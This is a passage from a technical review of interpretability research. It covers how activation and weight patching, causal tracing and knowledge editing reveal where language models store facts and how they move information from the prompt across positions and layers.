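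For the hidden states of two transformers, RSA was 0.78 and CKA was 0.96. Grant finds these values difficult to interpret because they are high even though swaps transfer almost nothing. But high similarity and failed swaps are compatible. If the vectors in both networks mostly reflect which token is at each position, then in both networks two items will have similar vectors and an item and a response will have different ones, so RSA and CKA will be high. A swap at one position can still fail because the computation at later positions uses the original tokens and depends little on any one vector.

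At the embeddings, RSA was instead lower than MAS. The two networks may arrange their few token vectors differently but both keep a direction that separates items from responses, and a swap along that direction is enough to change the count.

### What the worst direction hides

MAS reports the worst of the four directions, so the score for a recurrent network and a transformer can't be higher than the score for swaps within the transformer. In Grant and colleagues' earlier experiments, replacing a whole layer 1 vector at a response token left the transformers' behaviour unchanged about 95% of the time. If the transformers in the new comparison behave the same way, their swaps with a GRU will get a low score whatever the GRU's vectors contain. The low score therefore adds little to what was already known about the transformers.

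A transplant from the transformer into the GRU would be more informative on its own, because a GRU can't go back to the original tokens. If the transplant worked, it would show that the transformer's vector contains the remaining count in a form that a linear map can extract. It wouldn't show that the transformer uses that count, because the GRU would act much like a probe. Reporting all four directions separately would distinguish a transformer whose vectors lack the count from one whose later positions don't use it.

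### Depth or number of positions?

The contrast between 0.961 and 0.087 suggests that the networks share their embeddings but not their hidden states, but it may also reflect a difference in what the early experiment tried to change. The experiment changed one token's Input Value (+1 or −1) at the embeddings, whereas at the hidden states it tried to transfer the count or everything relevant to behaviour.

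A later version of the paper introduces stepwise swaps, which replace every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point. Grant designed them for networks that recompute their answer from earlier tokens. The later version uses them at the embeddings, but by default it replaces only one position at the hidden states. A difference between the embedding and hidden-state scores could therefore come from the layer, the number of positions replaced, or both.

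| | One position | Every position up to the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.961 for Input Value (early version) | used in the later version |
| After layer 1 | 0.087 (early version) | not reported for the counting transformers |

The success of a stepwise swap at the embeddings is also unsurprising. Within one network, swapping the whole embeddings is the same as editing the prompt, so it must work. Between networks, the map only has to translate a vocabulary of seven or eight tokens. So few vectors in a space of 40 or more dimensions will almost always be linearly independent, so a linear map can send each one to any chosen vector. A stitching map could therefore translate between the embeddings of any two such networks, even if one were untrained. MAS has less freedom because rotations preserve lengths and angles, but it still has far fewer distinct vectors to align at the embeddings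 than at the hidden states.

A matched experiment would fill all four cells of the table using the same networks, sequences and variable. Even within a single transformer, filling the missing cell would help show which layer adds up the tokens' contributions. After a stepwise swap of the whole layer 1 vectors, the next prediction must match the source, as with any whole-layer swap. At the following token, layer 1 still reads the target's original embeddings, while layer 2 reads the source's vectors from earlier positions. The model should then mostly follow the source if layer 1 passes on each token's contribution and layer 2 adds them up, or the target if layer 1 does the adding itself.

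The experimenter could also replace more positions at each layer, adding one at a time. If this made transfer at the hidden states succeed, the low score there would mostly reflect information spread over several positions rather than a lack of shared structure between the networks. The source and target prefixes would need to be the same length, or the experimenter would have to pad the shorter one. In the stepwise tests, Grant pads short targets with response tokens, which may change the count.

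Grant reports no such experiment on the counting transformers, but does use stepwise swaps on the hidden states of fine-tuned copies of a larger language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Grant fine-tuned some copies on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. Each swap covered every position up to the same point in the source and target texts, and the target model then had to produce the source's continuation. Transfer worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. All the copies came from the same original model, so their vectors probably had much in common before MAS aligned them. These tests used only stepwise swaps, so they can't show how much of the transfer depended on replacing many positions at once.

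## Stored facts in language models

Most of the transplants described so far moved information that the sequence itself determines, such as a count or an arrangement of objects. But when a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it has to retrieve the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Since 2022, researchers have used patching to find where this retrieval happens. The layer they find depends on the form of patching, and it is a poor guide to where editing the weights will change the fact.

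### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. The source and target runs used the same prompt, but in the target run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject (such as "Space Needle"). The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the source run into the target run.

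The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% without noise and 8.5% with it. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. (Meng and colleagues number layers from zero, so this is the sixteenth layer.)

Their map shows two regions with large effects. The "late site" is at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers, and any transformer would show it. The "early site" is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues present it as a new discovery. The architecture requires some effect at the subject in the lowest layers, but it doesn't require this effect to peak at the subject's last token or persist into the middle layers. In some cases, an earlier subject token matters instead. For example, when the model recalls that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered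 in Tokyo, the effect comes from the vectors at "Mitsubishi" rather than those at "Electric".

Restoring the output of one feed-forward or attention block had almost no effect. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, at the subject's last token, recovered up to 6.6 points with feed-forward outputs but only 1.6 with attention outputs. When the feed-forward outputs at that token were held at their noisy values, restoring a hidden state there had almost no effect in a low layer but worked nearly as well as before in a higher layer. The low-layer vector apparently identifies the subject, but feed-forward blocks in the middle layers still have to process it.

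Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that these blocks look up properties of the subject, that their outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. Researchers now often call the lookup "entity enrichment". In Geva and colleagues' 2023 version, early attention gathers information from a name's tokens into its last token, feed-forward blocks then add facts about the entity, and the last position of the prompt retrieves the relevant one. Neither version puts each fact in a single layer, and Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact.

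*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens and reports the same two sites in all four models studied.

The exact layer is less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL using different wordings. For the Eiffel Tower, the effect peaked at layer 16 with "is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These few examples suggest that no single layer supplies the fact for every wording.

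### Replacing the noise with a swap

A transplant from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" tests whether a vector from one intact run can change the working answer of another, overriding everything the target run has computed about the Colosseum. Causal tracing also inserts a vector from an intact run, but into a run where noise has disrupted the information about the subject. Ideally the noise leaves no competing answer, so the experiment tests whether the vector can restore the original one.

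Restoring the vector also recovers more information after noise than after a swap, because noise removes even the information that the two prompts in a swap share. A high score in causal tracing may therefore partly reflect general information, such as that the subject is a landmark.

Noise can also disrupt the components that would use the restored vector. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads at the last token copy a name from earlier in the sentence. On intact prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads switched to "John" and otherwise worked as before. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put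 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the earlier heads that direct this copying. This brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, a full recovery, after the swap, but only to 0.49 after noise. The restored values came from the same intact run in both cases, so the scores differ only because the rest of the network was in a different state.

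Zhang and Nanda also repeated the search for facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token in five neighbouring layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swaps did not. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper peak.

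The original method also makes the early site look more distinct by restoring several layers together and by measuring effects in probability. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may work together, or restoring them together may keep damaged information out, so the layer at the window's centre may have no special role. With swaps, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

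The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

These comparisons weaken the evidence that a narrow band of feed-forward layers supplies the answer, though they don't contradict the idea that information about a subject passes through its last token.

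### Which layers have to process the entity

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) look for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer, rather than measuring how much one vector matters. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts that the model answers correctly with a single token.

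One example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The first step uses an operation called lock, which copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every later layer at the same positions. These vectors then stop changing, while all other positions continue as usual. If the name is locked too early, the model gives an unhelpful answer such as "The". If it is locked after layer 9, the model still answers "German". The name needs no further processing after the earliest layer at which locking preserves the answer.

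The second step, isolate, identifies which of the earlier layers the name can skip. It uses vectors from a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English".

1. The researchers feed the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 5. In the skipped layers, they fill the name's positions with the vectors for "Bill Gates", so that later words can't read anything about Merkel there. The model answers "English", so this jump skips something necessary.
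2. They try a jump to layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", so the name can skip everything before layer 4.
3. Starting from the output of layer 4, they look for the longest jump that still works, which is to layer 8.

The search continues until locking the latest vector gives the right answer. The layers that remain form what Hochman and colleagues call a minimal path. They then search again for another way to reach the answer, this time allowing the path to end at any layer up to the last.

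| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer from which the entity needs no more processing | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

These layer numbers also start from zero, so an entity needs no more processing after about 5.6 layers in Llama and 9.0 in Qwen. On average, it needs about 4.9 of those layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen. "Non-contiguous" therefore describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the paths skip no layers.

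Hochman and colleagues interpret the end of a path as the point where the attribute, here "German", is fully available. The lock test doesn't quite establish that, because it only requires the locked vectors to contain enough for the rest of the model to find the answer. The model still runs every attention and feed-forward block at later positions, so the blocks at the last token could use the locked vectors to identify Angela Merkel as the subject and then retrieve the language.

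### Is the finished vector enough?

Hochman and colleagues also tested giving the finished vector to the later layers but not the earlier ones. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer after each of four interventions at the entity's positions. "Finished" vectors are those at the end of the path, and "wrong" vectors are those of the other entity.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
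|---|---|---|
| Normal path, then wrong vectors in all later layers | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Wrong vectors first, then finished vectors in all later layers | 44.5% | 56.1% |
| Finished vectors in the path's layers and all later layers, wrong vectors in skipped layers | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Finished vectors in every layer | 37.0% | 62.7% |

The first row shows that later layers still read the entity after the path ends. The second shows that the finished vectors alone are often not enough. This may be because other positions have already received information about Bill Gates in the early layers, which conflicts with what they later receive about Merkel. Such a conflict can't explain the failures in the last row, where no layer receives anything about Gates and the failure rate is still 37% in Llama and higher in Qwen. Early layers may need the entity's vectors in the form normally found at that depth.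 Similarly, in the looped transformers, a correct, readable state could still fail when the researchers inserted it at the wrong time.

Another test supports this explanation. In 50.1% of Llama's paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer on the path had to pass correct information to later positions as well as update the entity's own vectors. About 15% of all paths required this in the first layer. This surprised Hochman and colleagues, who didn't expect the model to have computed the attribute by then, but later positions may just need the entity's name.

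A transplant that replaces only the finished vector can therefore fail for about half of the facts, even if later layers normally depend on that vector, because some of the information those layers require has already moved out of the entity's position or must be present there in an earlier form.

### Several layers and several paths

The model needs every layer on a minimal path to make the fact usable, and most of these paths have several layers. No single layer is enough, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that each fact is stored in one layer. Hochman and colleagues go further and conclude that the weights of multiple layers store each fact.

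A layer can be necessary without storing any of the fact. It might retrieve part of the fact, but it might also combine "Angela" with "Merkel" or convert the result into a form that the next layer can use. Hochman and colleagues list retrieval and conversion as possible roles, and their method can't distinguish between them. One layer could hold the fact while the others prepare its input and output.

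Alternative paths are stronger evidence against a single location, but their strength depends on how much the paths overlap. Hochman and colleagues count any path that differs from the first as an alternative. Two paths with no layers in common would show that no single layer holds the only copy of the fact, but any layer they share could hold it. On average, the alternative paths use deeper layers and make much longer jumps. The researchers also joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other, which produced at least one new working path for 35.4% of Llama's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's.

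The depth of an alternative path also depends on the experiment. When the skipped layers received the most recent vectors for the correct entity instead of the wrong ones, the paths stayed about the same length but ended later, on average at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information forces the model to compute the attribute earlier. They also acknowledge that the model may not use these deeper paths in an ordinary run.

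### Self-repair

A path that the model uses only after an intervention is a backup. Researchers have found other backups in language models. When they remove an important component, later ones sometimes change their output and make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), call this self-repair and illustrate it with a small model:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, y is the output, and x is an internal value that normally equals u. They compare two versions of f:

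- **Erasure:** f = −x.
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Suppose u is 3. With erasure, y is 3 − 3 = 0, and it is still 0 if an experimenter sets x to 0. With self-repair, y is normally 3 + 0 = 3. If the experimenter sets x to 0, f supplies the missing 3, so y is 0 + 3 = 3. Removing x doesn't change y in either case, but with self-repair x normally provides all of y.

If the experimenter instead transplants x = 5 from another run, the erasure version still outputs 0, but the self-repair version outputs 5 + 3 = 8. This shows that x affects the self-repair version's output, although 8 isn't the answer to either run. Whether a component appears to matter can therefore depend on whether researchers remove its value or replace it.

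*The Hydra Effect* reports that these simple circuits are good models of how real language models behave. For stored facts, this means a model can still give the answer after losing a layer that normally supplies it. It also means an experiment like isolate, which fills many layers with the wrong entity, might activate paths that the model doesn't otherwise use.

### Tracing and editing

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), partly to test this. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the block's internal activity at the last token of the subject. To make the Space Needle's location Paris, ROME uses gradient descent to find an output v that makes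 the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the block returns the new value for this subject. C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and using its inverse limits how much the edit changes other memories.

On average across many facts, edits at the subject's last token carried over best to rephrased prompts when made around layer 18, close to the early site. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store facts.

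In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this holds for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change. For each fact, they made a ROME edit at each of nine layers and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

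The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that there was little variation in edit success to predict. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variance that the layer explains may therefore come from the last layer. But they found much the same with other measures of success, including how well edits carried over to paraphrases and whether they left similar subjects alone. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model produce a fact from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing. Across these tasks and four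 editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the layer explained.

The two studies are compatible because the best layers for editing can match the tracing results on average, even if tracing can't show which layer is best for a particular fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, many layers could store a fact, but only some do. They also argue that tracing shows where information is carried during a run, not where to intervene.

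Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works when it changes a necessary step in processing the entity, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. This explanation fits their finding that several layers are necessary, but they didn't test it by editing weights. It also doesn't explain by itself why edits to GPT-J worked at nearly every layer, since many layers are not on the minimal paths in the models they studied.

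Their first intervention may offer a simpler explanation. Replacing the entity's vectors after the end of the path changed the answer more than 99% of the time, so later positions must still read the entity at that stage. Because ROME chooses v to produce the new answer, an edit could work at any layer from which later positions still read the subject, whether or not that layer held the original fact.

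An example from Benz and colleagues also suggests that edits don't simply replace the original fact. They converted GPT-2 XL's intermediate vectors into word predictions to see at which layer each answer appeared. Before an edit, the first sign that Elon Musk was born in South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one.

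### Patching weights instead of vectors

With activation patching, it is hard to tell which layer produces information and which layers carry it. Replacing weights avoids this problem because the input and the earlier computation can stay the same.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, used this approach to study newly learned facts. They fine-tuned four language models on statements about invented films, each with two real actors. They then gave a model a prompt naming one actor and checked whether the other was among its top five predictions. At each token position, they could use either the original or the fine-tuned weights.

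Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered almost all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost no correct answers. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. If it was the name, the model had added the new fact to the name's vectors, as the enrichment account predicts. If it was the last token, the name's vectors can't contain the new fact, because they came from the original model, which was never trained on the film. The computation at the last token must have retrieved the fact itself. The lock test can't rule out this second route.

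The balance between the two routes varied across models. Retrieval at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, so the early site may matter less in newer models.

In Gemma and Llama, Nief and colleagues traced retrieval at the last token mainly to the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the network and the matrix that writes attention's output into the residual stream. The rest of the attention mechanism had to come from a model trained on sentences of the same form, but that model didn't need to have seen the fact in question. Attention apparently learns to find the relevant name, and the later components supply the co-star. Both routes were weaker when they fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, and facts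 from pretraining may be retrieved in yet another way.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared weights and activations directly. They studied how models follow instructions, such as answering entirely in capital letters, rather than how models recall facts. They gave the same input to a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and copied the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained model into the base model. They measured how closely the patched model's vector matched a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction, on a scale where the original base model scores 0 and the trained model scores 1.

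Sun and colleagues also ran the corresponding activation patch, which copies a component's output instead of its weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads severely damaged performance on the capital-letters task, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of that performance. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. They conclude that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on.

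They also traced which neurons supply the heads that activation patching had identified. On average, weight patching had also found 35% of these neurons. The tracing score and weight patching both use the differences in weights between the two models, so some overlap is likely and the result is weaker support than it seems.

Both weight-patching methods need two versions of a model, one of which lacks the fact or ability. If the base model already stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, swapping weights between it and a fine-tuned version can't show which weights store that fact.

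## Information from the prompt: how it moves between positions and layers

When the prompt contains the answer, a model doesn't need to retrieve it from its weights, but it still has to move the answer from the word that states it to the position that predicts the next token. Transplants can trace this route. They show that some models first move a reference to the answer and fetch the answer itself only near the end.

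### From the subject to the final token

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) gave the language model OLMo-2-13B two-sentence prompts. The first sentence might be "the linguist will see the student". The second describes the same event in the passive and stops before the last noun, as in "the student will be seen by the". The model should continue with "linguist". In the target prompt, "actor" replaced "linguist" in the first sentence.

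Researchers swapped one vector at a time, at each of the 14 tokens in every layer. In early layers, the swap worked at the subject of the first sentence, and in late layers it worked at the final "the". They ran the same test on Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

The architecture fixes where this path starts and ends, so a second experiment is more informative about what moves along it. For each layer, Zhang and McCoy fitted a formula that approximates the model's vectors as a sum of contributions from the subject, verb and object. They could then build a replacement vector without running the second prompt, by subtracting one subject's contribution and adding the other's. Across all layers and positions in OLMo, the effects of these artificial vectors matched those of real transplants almost perfectly (r = 0.9998).

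Zhang and McCoy take this as evidence that the vectors bind each word to its grammatical role. The patching test alone doesn't establish this, because both prompts have the same verb and object, so any formula that gives each subject its own additive contribution could pass. The result does suggest that a subject contributes nearly the same thing to the vector regardless of the rest of the sentence.

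### Following a chain of variables

Copying a name takes a single move. Looking up a variable that refers to another variable takes several, and the model has to find the right line each time. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs to see how it does this. Each program has 16 assignments, most of them irrelevant, and a last line that asks for one variable's value. A shortened example is:

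```
a = 8
b = a
c = b
#c:
```

The number can be up to four assignments away from the question, and the trained model gets more than 99.9% of new programs right.

To trace the number, Wu and colleagues ran a second program with a different number in the first line of the chain and swapped one vector at a time. In the example above, the 8 would travel roughly as follows:

1. It stays at the token "8" until about layer 6.
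2. In layers 6 and 7, attention heads copy it to the "a" in "b = a".
3. In layers 7 and 8, heads copy it from there to the "b" in "c = b".
4. At about layer 10 it is at the "c" in the last line, and heads in layer 11 move it to the colon, where the model predicts the answer.

Each vector along the way encodes both a value and the name of the variable it is assigned to. At the "a" in "b = a", for example, the vector encodes the number 8 and the name b. When a later line mentions b, the model can use the name to locate this vector and copy the number. The number and the name lie in separate subspaces. Wu and colleagues reduced the vectors to their 256 main directions, then trained classifiers to pick out 10 directions for the number and 26 for the name. Swapping only the components along the number directions gave the predicted answer in 92% of cases, and swapping only those along the name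 directions did so in 87%.

When the number is on the program's first line and the chain has two to four steps, the model takes a different route and copies the number straight to the final colon in layer 1. For programs with the number on line 1, a swap at the colon works more than 80% of the time by the start of layer 2. The model learned this shortcut early in training, when its accuracy was only 56%, and kept it after learning the general method. Averaging over all programs would therefore show the number in two places, at the colon in layer 2 and along the chain in layers 6 to 9, although the two effects come largely from different programs.

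In four-step programs, single swaps can't trace the number past the second assignment in the chain, even though the model still answers correctly. This may be because the information is spread over several positions by then.

### Moving a reference before the answer

Pretrained language models also use addresses. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what a character in a story believes. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee".

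The researchers found a mechanism they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query. This query matches the key made from the address, so the head copies the payload to the later token.

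In these stories, the reference information is mostly about order, such as whether a character or a drink came first or second. The model uses two lookbacks in a row, first from Carla and the cup to "the second drink", then from "the second drink" to "coffee". The table shows where each piece of information is located, based on the swaps.

| Layers | Position | What the vector holds |
|---|---|---|
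| 20–34 | The characters and objects | Their order in the story |
| 33–38 | The drinks | The address (which character and object) and the payload (the drink's order) |
| 34–52 | The final token | The pointer to the right drink |
| After 56 | The final token | The drink itself |

Prakash and colleagues found the clearest evidence for a pointer by transplanting the final token's vector from one story's run into another's. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. In the target story, the correct answer is "coffee", but the first drink is beer. When the vector was transplanted after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is correct for neither story. At those layers, the vector apparently encoded "the first drink", and later layers retrieved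 the matching drink from the target story.

A researcher who measured only the logits of "tea" and "coffee" could easily mistake this for a sign that the transplant had merely damaged the model, because "coffee" would become less likely without "tea" becoming the answer.

A swap can also fail to reveal information that the model uses in a lookback. When Prakash and colleagues changed the order information at the characters and objects, the change reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. To see an effect, they had to hold the drinks' vectors fixed so that only the pointer changed.

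Other stories include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does. If Carla can't see Bob, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his bottle. The researchers transplanted vectors from a story in which the character can see the other. Swapping the vectors at the visibility sentence changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and swapping those at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were swapped together. Prakash and colleagues explain that a single swap changes either the address or the pointer, so the two no longer match. The joint swap's success is less surprising than the two failures, because it comes closer to replacing a whole layer, which would have to change the answer. But the failures show that a search using only single swaps could easily miss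 information the model is still using across these eight layers.

### Rhymes and line breaks

A model could also move information early, to a position it will read from later. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this by giving models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and letting them write the second. A model that plans might store the rhyme at the line break, before writing the second line.

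They ran the same prompt with "fear" instead of "fright" and transplanted one vector from that run into the original, either at the last word or at the line break. They counted how many second lines rhymed with "fear". After one successful swap, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Each result comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

In the Qwen3 models, the swap worked at the last word and not at the line break:

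| Model | Last word, best single layer | Last word, all layers | Line break, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73% | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 76% | 1% |

Swapping single layers at the line break also had no effect beyond noise. The Qwen3 models apparently store the rhyme at the last word and read it from there while generating the second line. Swapping all layers at once has little more effect than swapping the best single layer, probably because a swap in a low layer already changes that position's vectors in the layers above. The increase with model size is less certain than it looks in the table because there were so few prompts. The 95% interval for the best layer is 25% to 72% for the smallest of these models and 55% to 93% for the largest.

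Of more than ten models from three families, only Gemma-3-27B moved the rhyme information to the line break. In its early layers, swapping the last word's vector changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, this effect dropped sharply while the effect of swapping the line break's vector rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They recorded what these heads would write at the line break if only the last word's vector came from the other prompt, then inserted just those outputs. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, close to the effect of replacing the whole vector.

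Smaller Gemma models showed no such transfer, and neither did Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Transplanting a key-value cache

Some models also move information to tokens that have no meaning of their own. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 54% of the time. With 100 or more filler tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer, accuracy rose to about 72%. A dot has the same embedding in every prompt, so any information about Mozart at these positions must arrive through attention.

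To test whether the model uses this information, they took 500 pairs of questions, each with a source and a target that had the same number to add but a different fact. At every layer, they replaced the target's key-value cache at the filler positions with the source's, and left the question unchanged. With 100 dots, the source's correct answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among next tokens. It became the model's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where the model had originally answered the source question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

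A cache transplant differs from replacing one hidden state. Suppose an experimenter replaces the vector at a single dot after layer 30 of DeepSeek V3, which has 61 layers. The table compares the keys and values that later positions can read at that dot after this replacement and after a cache transplant.

| Layer | After swapping the hidden state at layer 30 | After transplanting the cache |
|---|---|---|
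| 1–30 | The target's | The source's |
| 31 | The source's | The source's |
| 32–61 | Recomputed from the source's vector and the target's other positions | The source's |

After a hidden-state swap, the dot keeps attending to the target's question, so its vector may drift away from the source's. A cache transplant prevents this because the target's question can no longer affect the dot. It also gives each layer the information in the form normally found at that depth, and it replaces the cache entries from layers before the swap, which a hidden-state swap leaves unchanged. However, a cache transplant can't show which layer matters. Brauer and colleagues replaced the cache at all the filler positions together, so this first test doesn't show which dots matter either.

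The 13% figure may be low, given how much the transplant replaces, because the answer position can still read the target's question directly. The model often answers correctly that way without any filler. At layer 40, adding filler reduced the answer position's attention to the question from a peak of 15.8% to 3–4%. Since some attention remains, the question and the filler may compete as sources of information. The change in rank is also weaker evidence than a changed answer, because a transplant that damaged the target's own answer could make many other numbers more likely.

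Transplanting the filler cache had a similar effect when the model had to calculate the hidden value from numbers in the prompt. In these questions, one made-up variable depends on another, and the answer depends on both. The transplant moved the source's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of pairs but matched the source's in only 6.4%, so most of the changed answers were some other number.

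Another test does narrow down the positions. Brauer and colleagues asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers and added 50 dots, which took up 53 positions including the surrounding formatting. They converted the hidden states at these positions into word predictions and found 12 positions where the first atomic number was often the highest-ranked number. They then paired questions that differed only in the first element.

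| Cache positions replaced | Improvement in the rank of the source's answer | Source's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number is readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0% |

The second atomic number gave a similar pattern at a partly different set of 16 positions. The model therefore stores each number at particular dots, even though the dots are identical in the text.

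### Intermediate results that the model writes out

Most language models do better on hard problems when they write down their intermediate results in what researchers call a chain of thought. Each written result becomes part of the input for the next step. Knowing what happens to a result the model doesn't write down helps explain what this changes.

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) gave a model problems such as b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b, and asked for a. When the model answered directly, five token positions lay between the equation for b and the token before the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the vectors at all five positions, at every layer, with those from a problem with a different b. If these positions carried b towards the answer, the answer should have changed to match. It did so in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the vector at one of the original numbers changed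 the answer as predicted in 88–90%.

The model therefore doesn't pass b along by itself from token to token. It could still compute b at the end of b's equation and read it directly from there, or reuse the original numbers at the answer. The swap also produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs where the two answers differed, which is weak evidence that the five positions carry the final answer.

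Models can use an unwritten result in other tasks too. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that a city is in, without naming the country. Shalev Merin then replaced only the directions that encode the country, at the end of the city's name. The answer changed to match the new country 79 percentage points more often than it did when random directions were replaced.

The value of a is much easier to change when the model writes "b = 5" first. Replacing the directions for b at the written digit changed a as predicted in 81% of pairs. Shalev Merin points out that success here is close to guaranteed, because the written digit is itself the value of b.

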